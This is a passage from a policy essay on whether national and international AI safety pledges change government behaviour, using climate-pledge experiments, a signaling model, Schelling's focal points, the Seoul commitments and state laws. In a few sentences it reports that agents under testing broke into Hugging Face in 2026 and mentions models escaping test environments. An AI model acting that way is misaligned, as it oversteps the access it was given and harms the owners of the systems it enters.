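Criticism made a large difference only when the government had done part of what it promised. People already disapproved of a government that did nothing, and they saw little for a government to be ashamed of if it kept its promise. Without criticism, a government that moved from partial to full compliance gained 9 points of approval. If other countries criticized it only when it fell short, it gained about 30 points.

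The results in the column without criticism are less encouraging. A token cut raised approval by 47 points over doing nothing, and a cut five times as large added only 9 more. So if nobody criticizes it, a government can get most of the approval with a fifth of the cut.

Further experiments varied the government's reply and the identity of its critics. When the government that had cut 5 percent apologized and promised to do better, the loss of approval shrank from 22 points to 8. When it replied defiantly that other countries had no right to meddle, the loss was still 16 points. Republicans reacted less to criticism than Democrats did, and it made little difference whether the critics were allies. That last result weakens one worry from human rights research, in which some scholars have found that outside condemnation makes citizens rally behind their leaders. But the respondents had all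 read about the criticism, and many real voters would never hear of it, so Tingley and Tomz present their results as the potential effect of shaming.

Casler, Clark and Zucker (2024), in *Do Pledges Bind?*, think voters would object to a broken pledge even if no foreign government complained, because a target gives them an easy way to tell whether a politician is doing enough. They examined about 95,000 short television news clips about climate change from 2009 to 2020. Clips that mentioned Paris were about 10 percentage points more likely to contain words such as "meet", "fail" or "target", which are used to describe a country's performance as a success or failure.

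They then ran three experiments with American adults. In the first, 2,013 people repeatedly chose between two imaginary presidential candidates who differed in twelve ways, including age, party and tax policy. Rejecting the country's climate pledge lowered a candidate's expected vote share by 6 points, and only an unpopular tax plan lowered it more. Among Democrats the loss was 13 points, while Republicans slightly preferred the candidate who rejected the pledge. Party loyalty also offset much of the effect. In contests between the parties, Democrats chose their own party's candidate 67 percent of the time, and 60 percent of the time when that candidate rejected the pledge.

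In the second experiment, 1,232 people were told about a president whose policies either kept the country on course for its target or prevented it from meeting the target. On a scale from 0 to 1, average approval was 0.45 lower for the president who missed the target. Even Republicans disapproved, though much less strongly. If China and Europe were meeting their own targets, approval of the president who missed the target fell slightly further, from 0.31 to 0.25.

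These results don't show whether people cared about the pledge or simply wanted stronger climate policy. The third experiment, with about 2,000 people, was meant to separate the two. Everyone read about a president who had supported renewable energy, and half also read that independent monitors thought these policies made it much more likely that the country would reach its goal. The extra sentence raised approval from 0.546 to 0.583. This small increase is the most relevant figure for self-set pledges. It may overstate the pledge's effect, since people also learn from the monitors' verdict that the policies work, which they might welcome without any pledge.

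In earlier experiments, Tingley (2019), *International Commitments and Domestic Opinion*, found that Americans were much more willing to support emission controls in scenarios where their government had joined the Paris Agreement, even though its commitments were voluntary. A pledge could therefore help a group win people over before the government has broken any promise.

Astrid Dannenberg, Marcel Lumkowsky, Emily Carlton and David Victor surveyed more than 800 diplomatic and scientific experts who had registered for the UN climate conferences. According to UC San Diego's *Naming and Shaming Can be Effective to Get Countries to Act*, 77 percent accepted using official reports to compare countries' efforts, and 57 percent expected naming and shaming to substantially affect their own country's performance. Those who expected the largest effect tended to come from democracies with good institutions,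 strong public concern and ambitious pledges, as in Europe. Shaming seemed likely to be least effective in countries such as China.

These are the opinions of people with a professional stake in the process, not measurements of what governments did. They also suggest that criticism helps keep willing governments on course but has little effect on unwilling ones. The experts wanted scientists and neutral international organizations to do the shaming, but Carlton points out that such organizations rarely do it and campaign groups and the press are better at it.

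Both sets of experiments used a percentage target, so a government could visibly fall short. The AI declarations contain no equivalent of the 5 percent cut, and Casler and colleagues expect the pressure to weaken when pledges are vague.

### A model in which pledges change nothing

The experiments measure how voters respond to a given pledge, but politicians can foresee that response when they decide what to promise. *Pledge-and-Review, Domestic Politics, and Global Public Goods Provision* (Melnick 2025) builds this foresight into a model, which poses the most serious problem for defenders of pledges.

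In the model, a leader is either honest or captured. An honest leader has the same preferences as the typical voter, who wants a certain amount of effort on a shared global problem. A captured leader also serves a special interest, such as the fossil fuel industry, and so has more to lose from that effort. Voters cannot tell which kind of leader they have. They see the results of her first-term policy, which depend partly on chance, and then decide whether to re-elect her.

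With the letters simplified, and leaving out what other countries contribute, a leader chooses effort *e* to maximize

*e* − (*k*/2)*e*² + *R* × (chance of re-election)

where *k* is how costly she finds effort and *R* is how much she values staying in office. If there were no election, she would choose *e* = 1/*k*. Because there is one, she chooses

*e* = (1 + *q*)/*k*

Here *q* is the electoral reward for a little more effort. Melnick calls it a signaling premium because the leader works harder than she would like in order to look honest.

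One of Melnick's illustrations uses *k* = 0.5 for an honest leader, *k* = 1 for a captured one and *R* = 1, with random noise in the results with a standard deviation of 1. Without an election, the honest leader would choose an effort of 2 and the captured leader an effort of 1. Solving the model for these values gives *q* ≈ 0.32, so the election raises their efforts to 2.64 and 1.32. Voters re-elect a leader whose results exceed the midpoint of these two efforts, 1.98. The honest leader is re-elected about 75 percent of the time and the captured leader about 25 percent.

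Now add pledge-and-review. Before acting, the leader announces either an ambitious plan or a modest one, and an international organization publishes a somewhat imprecise report of it. The announcement costs nothing. Voters consider the report along with the results, and the bar for re-election becomes

midpoint + ln(*m*C/*m*H) / [*t*(*e*H − *e*C)]

where *e*H and *e*C are the efforts of the honest and the captured leader, and *m*H and *m*C are the probabilities that each would have produced this report. The precision of the results that voters see is *t*, which is 1 in the example. If an honest leader is the likelier source of the report, the logarithm is negative and the bar falls.

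Suppose that honest leaders always announced ambitious plans and captured leaders always announced modest ones, with efforts unchanged and the report matching the announcement exactly. A captured leader who announced a modest plan would face a bar of 2.36 and have a 15 percent chance of re-election. She would announce an ambitious plan instead, because that would lower the bar to 1.60 and raise her chance to 39 percent without any penalty.

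Once enough captured leaders do so, voters start to distrust ambitious plans. An honest leader may then do better to announce a modest one, but captured leaders can copy that too. The shifting stops only when both kinds of leader are equally likely to announce an ambitious plan. At that point *m*H equals *m*C, the logarithm is zero, and the bar returns to 1.98. Voters learn nothing from the pledge, so leaders choose the same effort they would have chosen without it.

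A better international reviewer would not help, because a precise report on an uninformative pledge is still uninformative. If pledges were informative, reports on them could either increase or reduce leaders' effort. Leaders would work harder to prove themselves after a middling report, but they would have less reason to try after a very good or very bad one, because it would nearly decide the election.

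Melnick and Smith show that parties can also use a pledge against their rivals. In their model, a government that misses its country's target faces international criticism, and an election takes place after the pledge is made but before the work to meet it. A party that favors climate policy can set a high target to constrain its opponents. A party that opposes climate policy may also set a high target if it mainly wants to win, because its rival would feel obliged to meet the target at a cost that voters dislike, while it would accept the criticism and do less. Boris Johnson's government pledged in 2020 to cut British emissions by at least 68 percent from 1990 levels by 2030. Less than three years later, his fellow Conservative Rishi Sunak delayed some of the measures needed to meet that target and hoped that Labour would look expensive by comparison. Labour still won the 2024 election,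 on other issues.

### How much of the model fits AI

The assumption of costless pledges fits the AI declarations very well. In Melnick's model, leaders of both kinds end up making similar promises because each is watching the other. A joint declaration makes the promises identical from the start, since every government signs the same text. A voter in Spain or Kenya could not tell from the Call for Control whether her government meant to act on it.

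The model assumes that all leaders want to look committed, which fits AI policy less well. Trump openly told the United Nations that he rejected international control of AI, whereas a captured leader in the model would have signed and done little. Trump may believe that his supporters value independence from foreign bodies more than AI safety, or he may sincerely think that restraint would help China. A leader who thinks restraint would help China would make little effort even if no industry had captured him, and voters who agree with him will not see low effort as a sign that something is wrong.

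Voters in the model also decide on this issue alone. Real voters consider prices, immigration and much else, which makes the electoral reward for effort on AI much smaller. The reward also depends on voters seeing some of the results. Independent groups can estimate a country's emissions, but a voter has almost no way to judge whether a government's testers examined an AI model thoroughly. If the noise in Melnick's example is five times as large, *q* falls from 0.32 to 0.08, and both leaders do little more than they would have done without an election.

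In the model, when voters can see very little of what a government has done, a clearer view increases the government's effort, but effort falls once the view becomes very clear. Melnick therefore suggests that international organizations help voters see how policies are carried out instead of collecting more plans. AI policy is surely an area where voters see very little.

The experiments suggest a different problem with the model, which assumes that voters judge leaders only by what the results reveal about them, not for breaking a promise. Respondents in the surveys by Casler and colleagues seemed to mind the broken promise itself, at least a little. If real voters do too, they will later punish a captured leader who copies an ambitious pledge and breaks it, which makes copying less attractive. Whether this happens in AI policy depends on how many people would notice a broken pledge and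 care.

### How many people would press for AI safety?

In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 10 percent were more excited than concerned. But the question covered everything from chatbots to jobs, and it did not measure whether that concern would change anyone's vote.

Even on climate change, scholars doubt that public opinion does much to push governments. Climate campaign groups have existed for decades, and Casler and colleagues cite a 2024 poll in which 39 percent of registered American voters called climate change very important to their vote. AI safety is a newer, vaguer and less partisan concern, so public pressure on it starts from a weaker position.

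Signatures are also easier to get than members. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. More than 100,000 people signed it. In Dai's terms, a signature shows a preference but provides neither electoral leverage nor information. A union or an environmental group has staff who read government reports and members who visit legislators' offices, and it still exists a year later, when the government is supposed to have kept its promise.

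The industry has money as well as expertise. In August 2025 its allies started Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI regulation, with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. The money helps those candidates, but it also makes part of the safety side's budget depend on a company that governments are supposed to oversee.

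Spending on this scale matters most when the public is not paying attention. A legislator who expects ten letters about AI and a large advertising campaign against her will think mainly about the campaign. But a broad coalition can still beat the industry on a visible vote. In July 2025, after opposition from state officials, child safety groups and musicians, the U.S. Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a provision that would have kept states from regulating AI for ten years. Few of these opponents were mainly concerned with catastrophic risk, and they were defending powers that states already had. It would be harder to hold them together behind a pledge on, say, testing models for dangerous biological knowledge.

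### After the break-ins of 2026

The incidents of 2026 could have drawn some of the missing attention. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Another incident involved the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Unlike forecasts, such incidents have victims who can complain, and ministers have to answer for them. The Medicare case also brings the danger closer to people who have health records but have never heard of frontier models.

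Heads of government responded with the Call for Control, the White House accord and the Paris Declaration, all within about four months of the Hugging Face break-in. The timing suggests that the incidents made it politically harder to appear to do nothing. It does not show that they made it harder to do *little*, which is where criticism had its effect in the climate experiments. Even after the Medicare incident, Australia signed only the Call and not the later declaration, which contains more commitments.

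Attention of this kind can also fade before a government has to deliver anything. Signs of a lasting constituency would include groups that gained members and money after the summer, legislators who kept asking about the promises, or a politician who lost votes over them. Until such signs appear, the incidents are better evidence of alarm among leaders than of a new movement. Alarm alone would give leaders of every sort a reason to sign, which is what Melnick's model would predict.

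### Smaller groups with some leverage

A small group can make a government uncomfortable without a mass movement. Dai's account depends on leverage and information, and such a group can have a good deal of both.

Company employees are the obvious candidates to apply domestic pressure. They know things that regulators do not, and companies need their skills. In July 2026, industry employees issued a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". Employees already have access to the complex systems that Trump says outsiders can hardly get into. They can tell the public that a danger exists, and in some cases that a company or a government has misdescribed it. But their leverage is over their employers, and it may affect a government only if the press or a legislature takes up the matter. They also risk their careers. The whistleblower channels in the Paris Declaration would therefore strengthen the position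 of people who could report on other promises, which makes the channels a more valuable commitment than their modest wording suggests.

Hospitals, banks and power companies have a narrower interest in defending their own computer networks. They would like early warning of what a new model can do to their systems. Governments already listen to them, and they could press hard for a pledge to share test results on hacking, since they would use the results themselves. They have much less reason to lobby on loss of control or on how fast companies train new models.

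Insurers can make carelessness more expensive without persuading voters. If an insurer charged more to companies that deployed untested systems, those companies would want credible tests and might ask the government to provide them. But insurers can also refuse to cover AI-related losses, and in 2025 several American insurers, including W. R. Berkley and Great American, asked state regulators to let them exclude such losses from some policies. Exclusions leave the loss with the customer, who may then complain to the government, but they do not make the insurer an advocate of safety. Insurance also would not help with a global catastrophe, because nobody could collect on a policy.

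Legislators control budgets, can summon ministers and have staff who can follow a subject for years. A single committee chair who asks every six months whether a safety institute has opened may do more than a large but brief protest. A pledge that names a date helps, because legislators then know when to ask whether it has been met. The weakness of this channel is its dependence on individuals, who may lose interest or lose their seats.

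In the United States, state governments may matter more than any of these. California passed a law in September 2025 that requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns. Because the main developers do business in California, its legislature can require information from them even when the federal government does not. A national pledge could give state politicians something to cite when they ask for more, but California passed its law without one, so the law is not evidence that pledges add to what state politics can already do.

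These groups are more likely to use a pledge that matches their own interests. Network defenders might support a pledge on testing for hacking, and employees might support one on whistleblowing. A pledge to slow development has more diffuse supporters and much better organized opponents, so mobilization for it is weakest, and it is also the measure governments have the most reason to avoid.

### States without competitive elections

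The same mechanism can exist where voters cannot remove the government, but the pressure has to come from other people. Melnick notes that the voter in his model could stand for a member of the elite whose support keeps a leader in power. In China, that might mean senior officials, security agencies or the heads of important companies. If some of them feared an uncontrollable AI system, an international pledge might help them argue within the government for more testing. Observers abroad would see little of this argument and could not easily tell whether the pledge had affected it.

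Public criticism is a poor way to help them. *Strategic objectives underpin national climate pledges* notes that formal models predict more concern about compliance in democracies, where leaders face greater domestic penalties for breaking their word, and that campaign groups also shame democracies more often. The experts in Dannenberg's survey had similar doubts about China. Tingley and Tomz recount that the Chinese government has answered foreign criticism on human rights by accusing Western states of using the issue for political leverage. It could easily dismiss criticism of its AI policy from a competitor in AI in the same way, and an official who agreed with the criticism might look disloyal.

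Casler and colleagues point to some evidence that elites in autocracies punish leaders who back down, but doubt that this extends to climate policy. AI could be different if officials see losing control of it as a threat to the state's authority. Such officials would want better control of AI even without a pledge. A pledge could give them an occasion to raise the subject, and perhaps access to foreign test methods, but it is very unlikely to give them more power.

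Bahrain, which signed the Paris Declaration, and the United Arab Emirates, which signed the Call for Control, differ from China in that neither is a frontier host state. Both may want to look like responsible places to invest in AI, so their main audience may be foreign companies and partner governments. If those partners reward the signature and never ask what followed, the easiest course is to sign and do nothing more. If they ask for evidence before sharing models or data, the pledge may lead to some work even though no domestic group demanded it.

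## Focal points: common thresholds, definitions and safety frameworks

Partners that ask for evidence before sharing models or data may each ask for something different. If Canada wants test results for every model above a certain size, Japan wants a company's written safety policy and France wants reports of dangerous incidents, a willing government may satisfy only one of them. All three would do better to ask for the same evidence, and they may not care much which kind it is. Even without pressure from voters, a pledge could help by showing governments which evidence to agree on.

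### Heads or tails

People can often agree on a meeting point without talking. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), the economist Thomas Schelling tried this kind of coordination with a game in which two players each write down heads or tails. If their answers match, both win money, but in unequal amounts; otherwise, neither gets anything. The table gives the prizes in dollars, with player A's first.

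| | B writes heads | B writes tails |
|---|---|---|
| A writes heads | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| A writes tails | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Sixteen of the 22 people who played A wrote heads, and so did 15 of the 22 who played B. The prizes don't favor heads, but people usually name it first. Most B players therefore settled for the smaller prize, since writing tails would probably have left them with nothing.

If we pair these A and B players at random, their answers match only 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if they tossed coins. An A player then wins $1.66 on average instead of $1.25, while a B player still gets $1.25. Nearly all the gain from the common choice therefore goes to the A players, whom heads already favored. A government whose own rules become the international standard is in the same position as an A player.

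Schelling got stronger results when one option was unique. He asked people playing the commanders of two armies to each draw a boundary on a map, knowing that the two lines had to match. Fourteen of 22 commanders on one side and 14 of 23 on the other chose the river. Roads would have served as well, but there were several. Extra information made the obvious choice stand out less. When two players had to divide a tax bill, most split it in proportion to their incomes, but most split it equally when Schelling added details about family size and spending habits. A summit declaration with thirty aims has the same defect as the tax problem with the added details.

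*The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008) reports experiments in which players often coordinated when the prizes were equal, but much less often when one side stood to gain even slightly more than the other from a given choice. The same problem may arise with safety standards, because governments seldom have equal stakes in them.

### When a common point helps

All these players wanted to match each other's choices. In *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, Myerson (2009) compares two games in which each side can be friendly or aggressive, to see what changes when players might not want to match. The table gives one player's payoff.

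| | Stag hunt, other friendly | Stag hunt, other aggressive | Prisoner's dilemma, other friendly | Prisoner's dilemma, other aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Aggressive | 4 | 2 | 5 | 2 |

In the stag hunt, each side does best by matching the other's choice. If *p* is the chance that the other side will be friendly, friendliness is the better choice when 5*p* is greater than 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), that is, when *p* is above two-thirds. A public signal that both sides notice can raise *p* above that level, and then each side has a reason to follow it. In the prisoner's dilemma, aggression is better whatever the other side does, so no value of *p* makes friendliness the better choice.

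Two AI powers in a race may each prefer to pause if they expect the other to, depending on how their governments rate the danger. In the winner-takes-all example from Roussel and colleagues, if losing control is three times as bad as a safe win is good, a state prefers to pause once it thinks its rival is about 50 percent likely to pause.

Myerson's notes describe one way out of the prisoner's dilemma, which is to follow it with a stag hunt. A player who cheats in the first game gains 2 but loses 3 in the second if the other side then turns aggressive. The threat of that response works only if both players know what counts as cheating and can see when it happens. A common definition can settle what counts as cheating, but it cannot guarantee that anyone will see it happen.

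Focal points most naturally suit common formats for test results or incident reports, because states mostly benefit from using the same format as others. For a limit on training, choosing a good number is not enough.

### Environmental goals

The historical record offers less support for the mechanism. *When Do Aspirational Goals Matter* (Benveniste, Moravcsik and Oppenheimer, 2025) searched 696 international environmental agreements on 73 issues for goals that were specific and ambitious but not legally binding, such as the Paris Agreement's aim of limiting warming to 1.5°C. Eight issues remained after the study excluded agreements that also set binding technical targets for the same purpose, and then small local problems.

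The study considers six ways such a goal might change policy. It could give governments a focal point or a credible sign of what other governments want. It could spread scientific knowledge, or make a policy seem legitimate to leaders. Cities and companies might adopt the goal without waiting for their governments, or people within a country might use it to press a reluctant government. Finally, it could strengthen support in countries already willing to act, whose new technology and market rules then draw in others, much as in Hale's model.

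In five of the eight cases, including fisheries, desertification and climate policy before Paris, Benveniste and her colleagues found no costly policy change that the goal could have caused. Policy on oil discharges from tankers did change, but they attribute this to a large oil spill, a cheaper way of operating tankers and American threats to impose equipment rules. On acid rain, most governments did what they had already planned, and the goal had at most a marginal influence on Britain. The ozone case is the most favorable to the idea that goals change policy. Britain went from resisting controls on ozone-depleting chemicals to leading the effort within about a year. Campaigners pressed for the change, but a new scientific assessment may explain it equally well.

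They found no support for the focal point mechanism in any of these cases. The possible effects came through domestic mobilization and, for ozone, through countries that were already willing. When presenting the study later that year, Benveniste (2025) added that wealth, the cost of cutting pollution, domestic support and relative power explained more of the policy change.

This is strong evidence that a broad aim, like those in the Call for Control, won't coordinate anyone, but weaker evidence against a common technical standard. Although specificity was one of the study's criteria, under the acid rain convention states were to reduce pollution "as far as possible", which gives them nothing exact to match. The study also excluded agreements with binding technical targets, and with them many of the cases where an exact common standard might have worked.

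In the tanker case, owners complied almost completely with an expensive rule to install separate ballast tanks, while crews went on discharging more oil than the limits allowed. This is probably because an inspector in port can see a tank but not what a ship did at sea a week earlier.

### From Seoul to state law

The best AI example comes from companies, although two governments arranged it. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Britain and South Korea announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to AGORA's database entry *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would publish a safety framework by the French summit in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, explain how the company would stay below them, and state what it would do if it could not. In the extreme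 case, the company would not develop or release the model.

The companies agreed on a type of document and a date, but each chose its own thresholds. Four more companies joined shortly before the French summit: Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI (MLex, 2025).

By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published frameworks: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. This count comes from *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's undated index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six signatories without a framework: Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and all three Chinese signatories (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI). Of the other two, IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung's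 framework covered AI that runs on its devices.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Zhipu, signed a set of AI Safety Commitments announced by a think tank under China's industry ministry. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, found that these shared the Seoul text's undertakings on adversarial testing, transparency and internal safety organization, sometimes in identical language, and concluded that it had probably inspired them directly. But the Chinese version did not focus on the most demanding part of the Seoul text, the red lines, which are levels of risk that a company promises not to cross. Singer suggests that this was because Beijing did not want to look restrictive while it was relying on AI for economic growth.

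Legislators and regulators then adopted the idea of a safety framework. Developers of the most capable models need one to follow the European Union's Code of Practice of July 2025, which companies may use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. California's SB 53 of September 2025 requires one, and New York's RAISE Act will from January 2027.

| | Safety framework | Training compute | Deadline for reporting serious incidents |
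|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Goes to the EU's AI Office | 10^25 operations | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California, SB 53 | Public | 10^26 operations | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York, RAISE Act | Public | 10^26 operations | 72 hours |

Illinois has taken up the subject in SB 315. It was already considering published safety protocols and yearly outside audits by June 2025, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). Audits would go further than the Seoul form, because someone outside the company would examine what it does.

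### Did Seoul cause the convergence?

Three companies published safety frameworks before the Seoul summit. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind released its own four days before the summit. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) treats the three as more detailed versions of what the Seoul signatories promised. The Seoul commitments could still have served as a focal point, since people often converge on whatever already exists. The summit's effect depends on whether the other companies would have followed without it.

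The timing suggests that the Seoul commitments made some difference. During the French summit, Wildeford noted in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that Amazon, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI had all just released frameworks. A shared deadline explains this cluster better than a gradual change in opinion. This shows that Seoul affected when those companies published, but not that they would otherwise have published nothing. All 12 publishers had signed the commitments, but companies that intended to publish anyway had the least reason not to sign.

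Shared authors are another explanation for the similarity. Scott Singer, who analyzed the Chinese commitments, was one of the two lead writers of the California report. Reviewers of its draft included Yoshua Bengio, Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI and Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI. When a small group of specialists advises on one text after another, the texts will resemble each other even if no company or government is trying to match the rest.

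Selling in several markets also gives companies a reason to adopt common frameworks. A company that sells in both Europe and California will want one framework that satisfies the rules in both. Since those rules appeared, a company's publication of a framework has been weak evidence that the Seoul pledge changed its behavior.

Wildeford describes a process that does fit Schelling's theory. Courts deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what comparable companies do. If most of them publish and follow safety frameworks, a company without one faces a greater legal risk, so its best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. This gives a voluntary practice some force before any legislature acts, at least in countries where victims can sue.

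The Seoul commitments probably led companies to publish frameworks sooner and in a more uniform format. They also gave lawmakers an example of something companies could evidently produce. There is much less evidence that they led companies to agree on how much risk is too much.

Governments have not done even the first part. The French summit ended without the thresholds for severe risk that ministers had discussed at Seoul. Companies had three published examples to imitate, but ministers had no national pledge on thresholds to copy, and their statement did not make any single government responsible for writing the first one.

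### Four possible meeting points for states

A focal point for national pledges should be easy to identify, verifiable, and still useful in several years. The ratings here are judgments based on the evidence so far.

| | Salient? | Checkable? | Durable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Yes, but two numbers compete | Mostly, with company records | No |
| Capability threshold | The danger is, the exact line is not | With difficulty | Yes, if tests improve |
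| Incident deadline | Yes | The rule is, missed reports are not | Yes |
| Pre-release testing | Yes | Yes, for the institute involved | Partly |

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Regulators like it because a developer can estimate it before training starts. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations. Joe Biden's executive order of 2023 set its reporting threshold at 10^26. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California and New York chose the same number for their laws, making it one of the clearest focal points in AI policy. No scientific finding shows that serious danger starts at exactly that level.

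With two numbers in use, a model that takes 3 × 10^25 operations to train falls under the European rule but below the American line. That could be settled by negotiation. A bigger problem is that developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. If the computation needed halves every *h* months, then after *t* months it is

*C*(*t*) = *C*(0) × 2^(−*t*/*h*)

Suppose, for illustration, that *h* is 12. A capability that took 10^26 operations in late 2023 would take 1.25 × 10^25 three years later, and four months later it would fall below the European threshold as well. A government could then keep its pledge to examine every model above 10^26 without ever examining the capability that had first worried it.

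DeepSeek reported that V3, the base for the R1 model that startled the industry in January 2025, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of text). By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. Training compute also excludes the extra computation that reasoning models use when they answer a question.

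Lowering a compute threshold would catch dangerous models that fall below it, along with many harmless ones. Bommasani and colleagues therefore want policymakers to be able to replace compute with another measure as well as change the threshold. But each change weakens the focal point, because states that update at different times no longer share the same threshold. Compute works better as a quick way to decide which developers must answer further questions than as a measure of danger.

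A capability threshold specifies what a model must not be able to do unless extra safeguards are in place. *AI risk thresholds*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, suggested that governments start with thresholds for a model's ability to help make biological agents, copy itself, and alter its own code. It argued that experts could agree on provisional thresholds before the science was settled, as they have for radiation and food safety.

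These thresholds stay relevant when training becomes cheaper, but it is hard to tell whether a model has crossed one because the tests are still unreliable. "Helps a novice make a pathogen" is easy to remember, but two competent institutes could disagree about whether a particular model does. The Seoul text's definition of frontier AI has a similar weakness. It covers models that match or exceed the most advanced ones available, so it never goes out of date, but nobody can say in advance exactly which models it includes.

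**Incident deadlines.** A promise to make developers report serious incidents within 72 hours is much easier to check, because anyone can read a country's law to see whether it contains the rule. The 72-hour limit is also familiar, since European data protection law already gives companies that long to report many breaches of personal data. Improvements in training efficiency don't affect the deadline.

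Defining what must be reported is harder than setting a deadline. If one country counts only deaths while another also counts a model's escape from its test environment, their reports won't be comparable even if they share a deadline. Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting with a narrow, tightly defined set of harms and widening it as reports come in. They also warn that even mandatory reporting systems, such as those for vaccine reactions, can miss many cases. A government could therefore keep its pledge by passing a reporting rule that companies then ignore.

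**Testing before release** is simple to check, because the release date is public and the national institute knows whether it got the model first. That knowledge brought an early failure to light. Four large developers agreed at Bletchley to let governments test models before release, but in late April 2024 Politico reported that three of them had yet to give the British institute that access, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) recounts.

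Two governments can still mean very different things by testing. One institute may get a month with the full model, while another gets two days with a version that refuses dangerous requests. The release date is also becoming a less useful marker. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing, so a rule that applied only just before public release might have taken effect too late. A durable rule would also have to cover powerful models that companies use internally.

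The deadline for reporting incidents looks the most promising of the four for a first round of pledges, provided that governments agree on which incidents must be reported as well as how many hours are allowed. Testing before release would be more useful where an institute already has access to models. Neither would settle how much risk a government should accept.

### When states settle on too little

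A focal point can also lead everyone to a poor result. In Myerson's stag hunt, two aggressive players get 2 each, though they would get 5 each if both were friendly. But a player who becomes friendly alone gets nothing. A government that wants to go beyond a weak common standard faces a similar problem if its companies can truthfully complain that every other country asks for less.

The ozone negotiations of 1987 came close to this. The Montreal Protocol's target of a 50 percent cut was roughly halfway between an American proposal of 95 percent and other states' preference for a freeze. European countries could have met it just by banning the chemicals in spray cans, leaving other uses free to grow. But the target did not limit ambition for long, and by 1992 governments had agreed on a full phaseout by 1996. By then the evidence showed much worse damage, and the protocol had also named elimination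 as the final aim, which made it hard to present a 50 percent cut as enough.

New York's experience was less encouraging, because the common standard may have weakened a strict bill. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. As a condition of signing it, Governor Kathy Hochul obtained changes that removed this ban and replaced much of the text with wording close to California's, though New York kept its shorter reporting deadline. Without California's example, Hochul might have vetoed the bill, so the common standard may also have saved a modest law.

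The United States and China would also be tempted to settle for the easiest common text, which would combine what companies on both sides have already promised, mostly adversarial testing and transparency. They would be most likely to leave out red lines.

This makes the first specific proposal unusually important. In another of Schelling's games, one player proposed a letter before the organizer cut off communication. Five of the eight people in that role then chose the proposed letter, as did eight of the nine in the other role, who had little else to guide them. Anthropic made the first such proposal in frontier AI, and the type of framework that spread from it lets each company set its own thresholds. A government that wants outside limits would do well to publish a usable version of them before other governments base their laws on the companies' frameworks.

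## Learning: reporting and review where companies hold the expertise

A government has to know what dangerous models can do before it can publish usable limits on them. Reporting and review might help it learn this, as well as which policies work, what they cost, and what other governments are doing.

Each of these can change policy. A minister who thought AI posed little danger may reconsider if testers find that a new model can break into the country's power grid. If a neighbor shows that ten people can run an incident reporting system, a government that expected to need fifty may decide to build one. A government that learns others actually test models before release has less reason to fear that it alone will slow its companies down.

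A review like the Paris Agreement's examines governments, so it mostly yields information about policies and about what other states are doing. Information about the danger itself has to come from elsewhere. It comes largely from published science for climate change, but companies hold much of it for frontier AI, and governments cannot share it in a review if none of them has it.

### From a report to a changed policy

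In *Understanding Pledge and Review*, Raiser, Çalı and Flachsland brought together research on review outside climate policy. They found 3,552 papers that might be relevant, kept 78, and compared five systems. The World Trade Organization (WTO) reviews its members' trade policies, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) reviews its members' economic policies. In the UN's Universal Periodic Review, governments examine one another's human rights records. Committees of experts monitor compliance with the UN's human rights treaties, and the International Labour Organization (ILO) monitors compliance with labor standards.

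Six factors recurred in the research on all five: how accurate the information is, whether the reviewers are experts or other governments, whether reviews are repeated, what resources the reviewers have, how open the process is, and how practical the recommendations are. To see where each one matters, suppose Japan has pledged to test every new frontier model for hacking ability before release, and a review takes place two years later.

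The review starts with Japan's own report. Four of the five systems rely mainly on what states report about themselves. Japan might truthfully report that it tested nine models but leave out that it had only two days with six of them. Other governments might not have the staff to write a proper report. The IMF avoids this by sending its own staff to collect the information. The human rights committees also accept "shadow reports" from campaign groups, although governments often find these too critical to be useful.

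Experts then question the report and, with enough time, would ask how long each test lasted. But Raiser and colleagues found that reviewers were short of resources everywhere except at the IMF. The IMF's budget was about $1.19 billion, compared with $203 million for the UN climate secretariat, which has to organize the Paris reviews.

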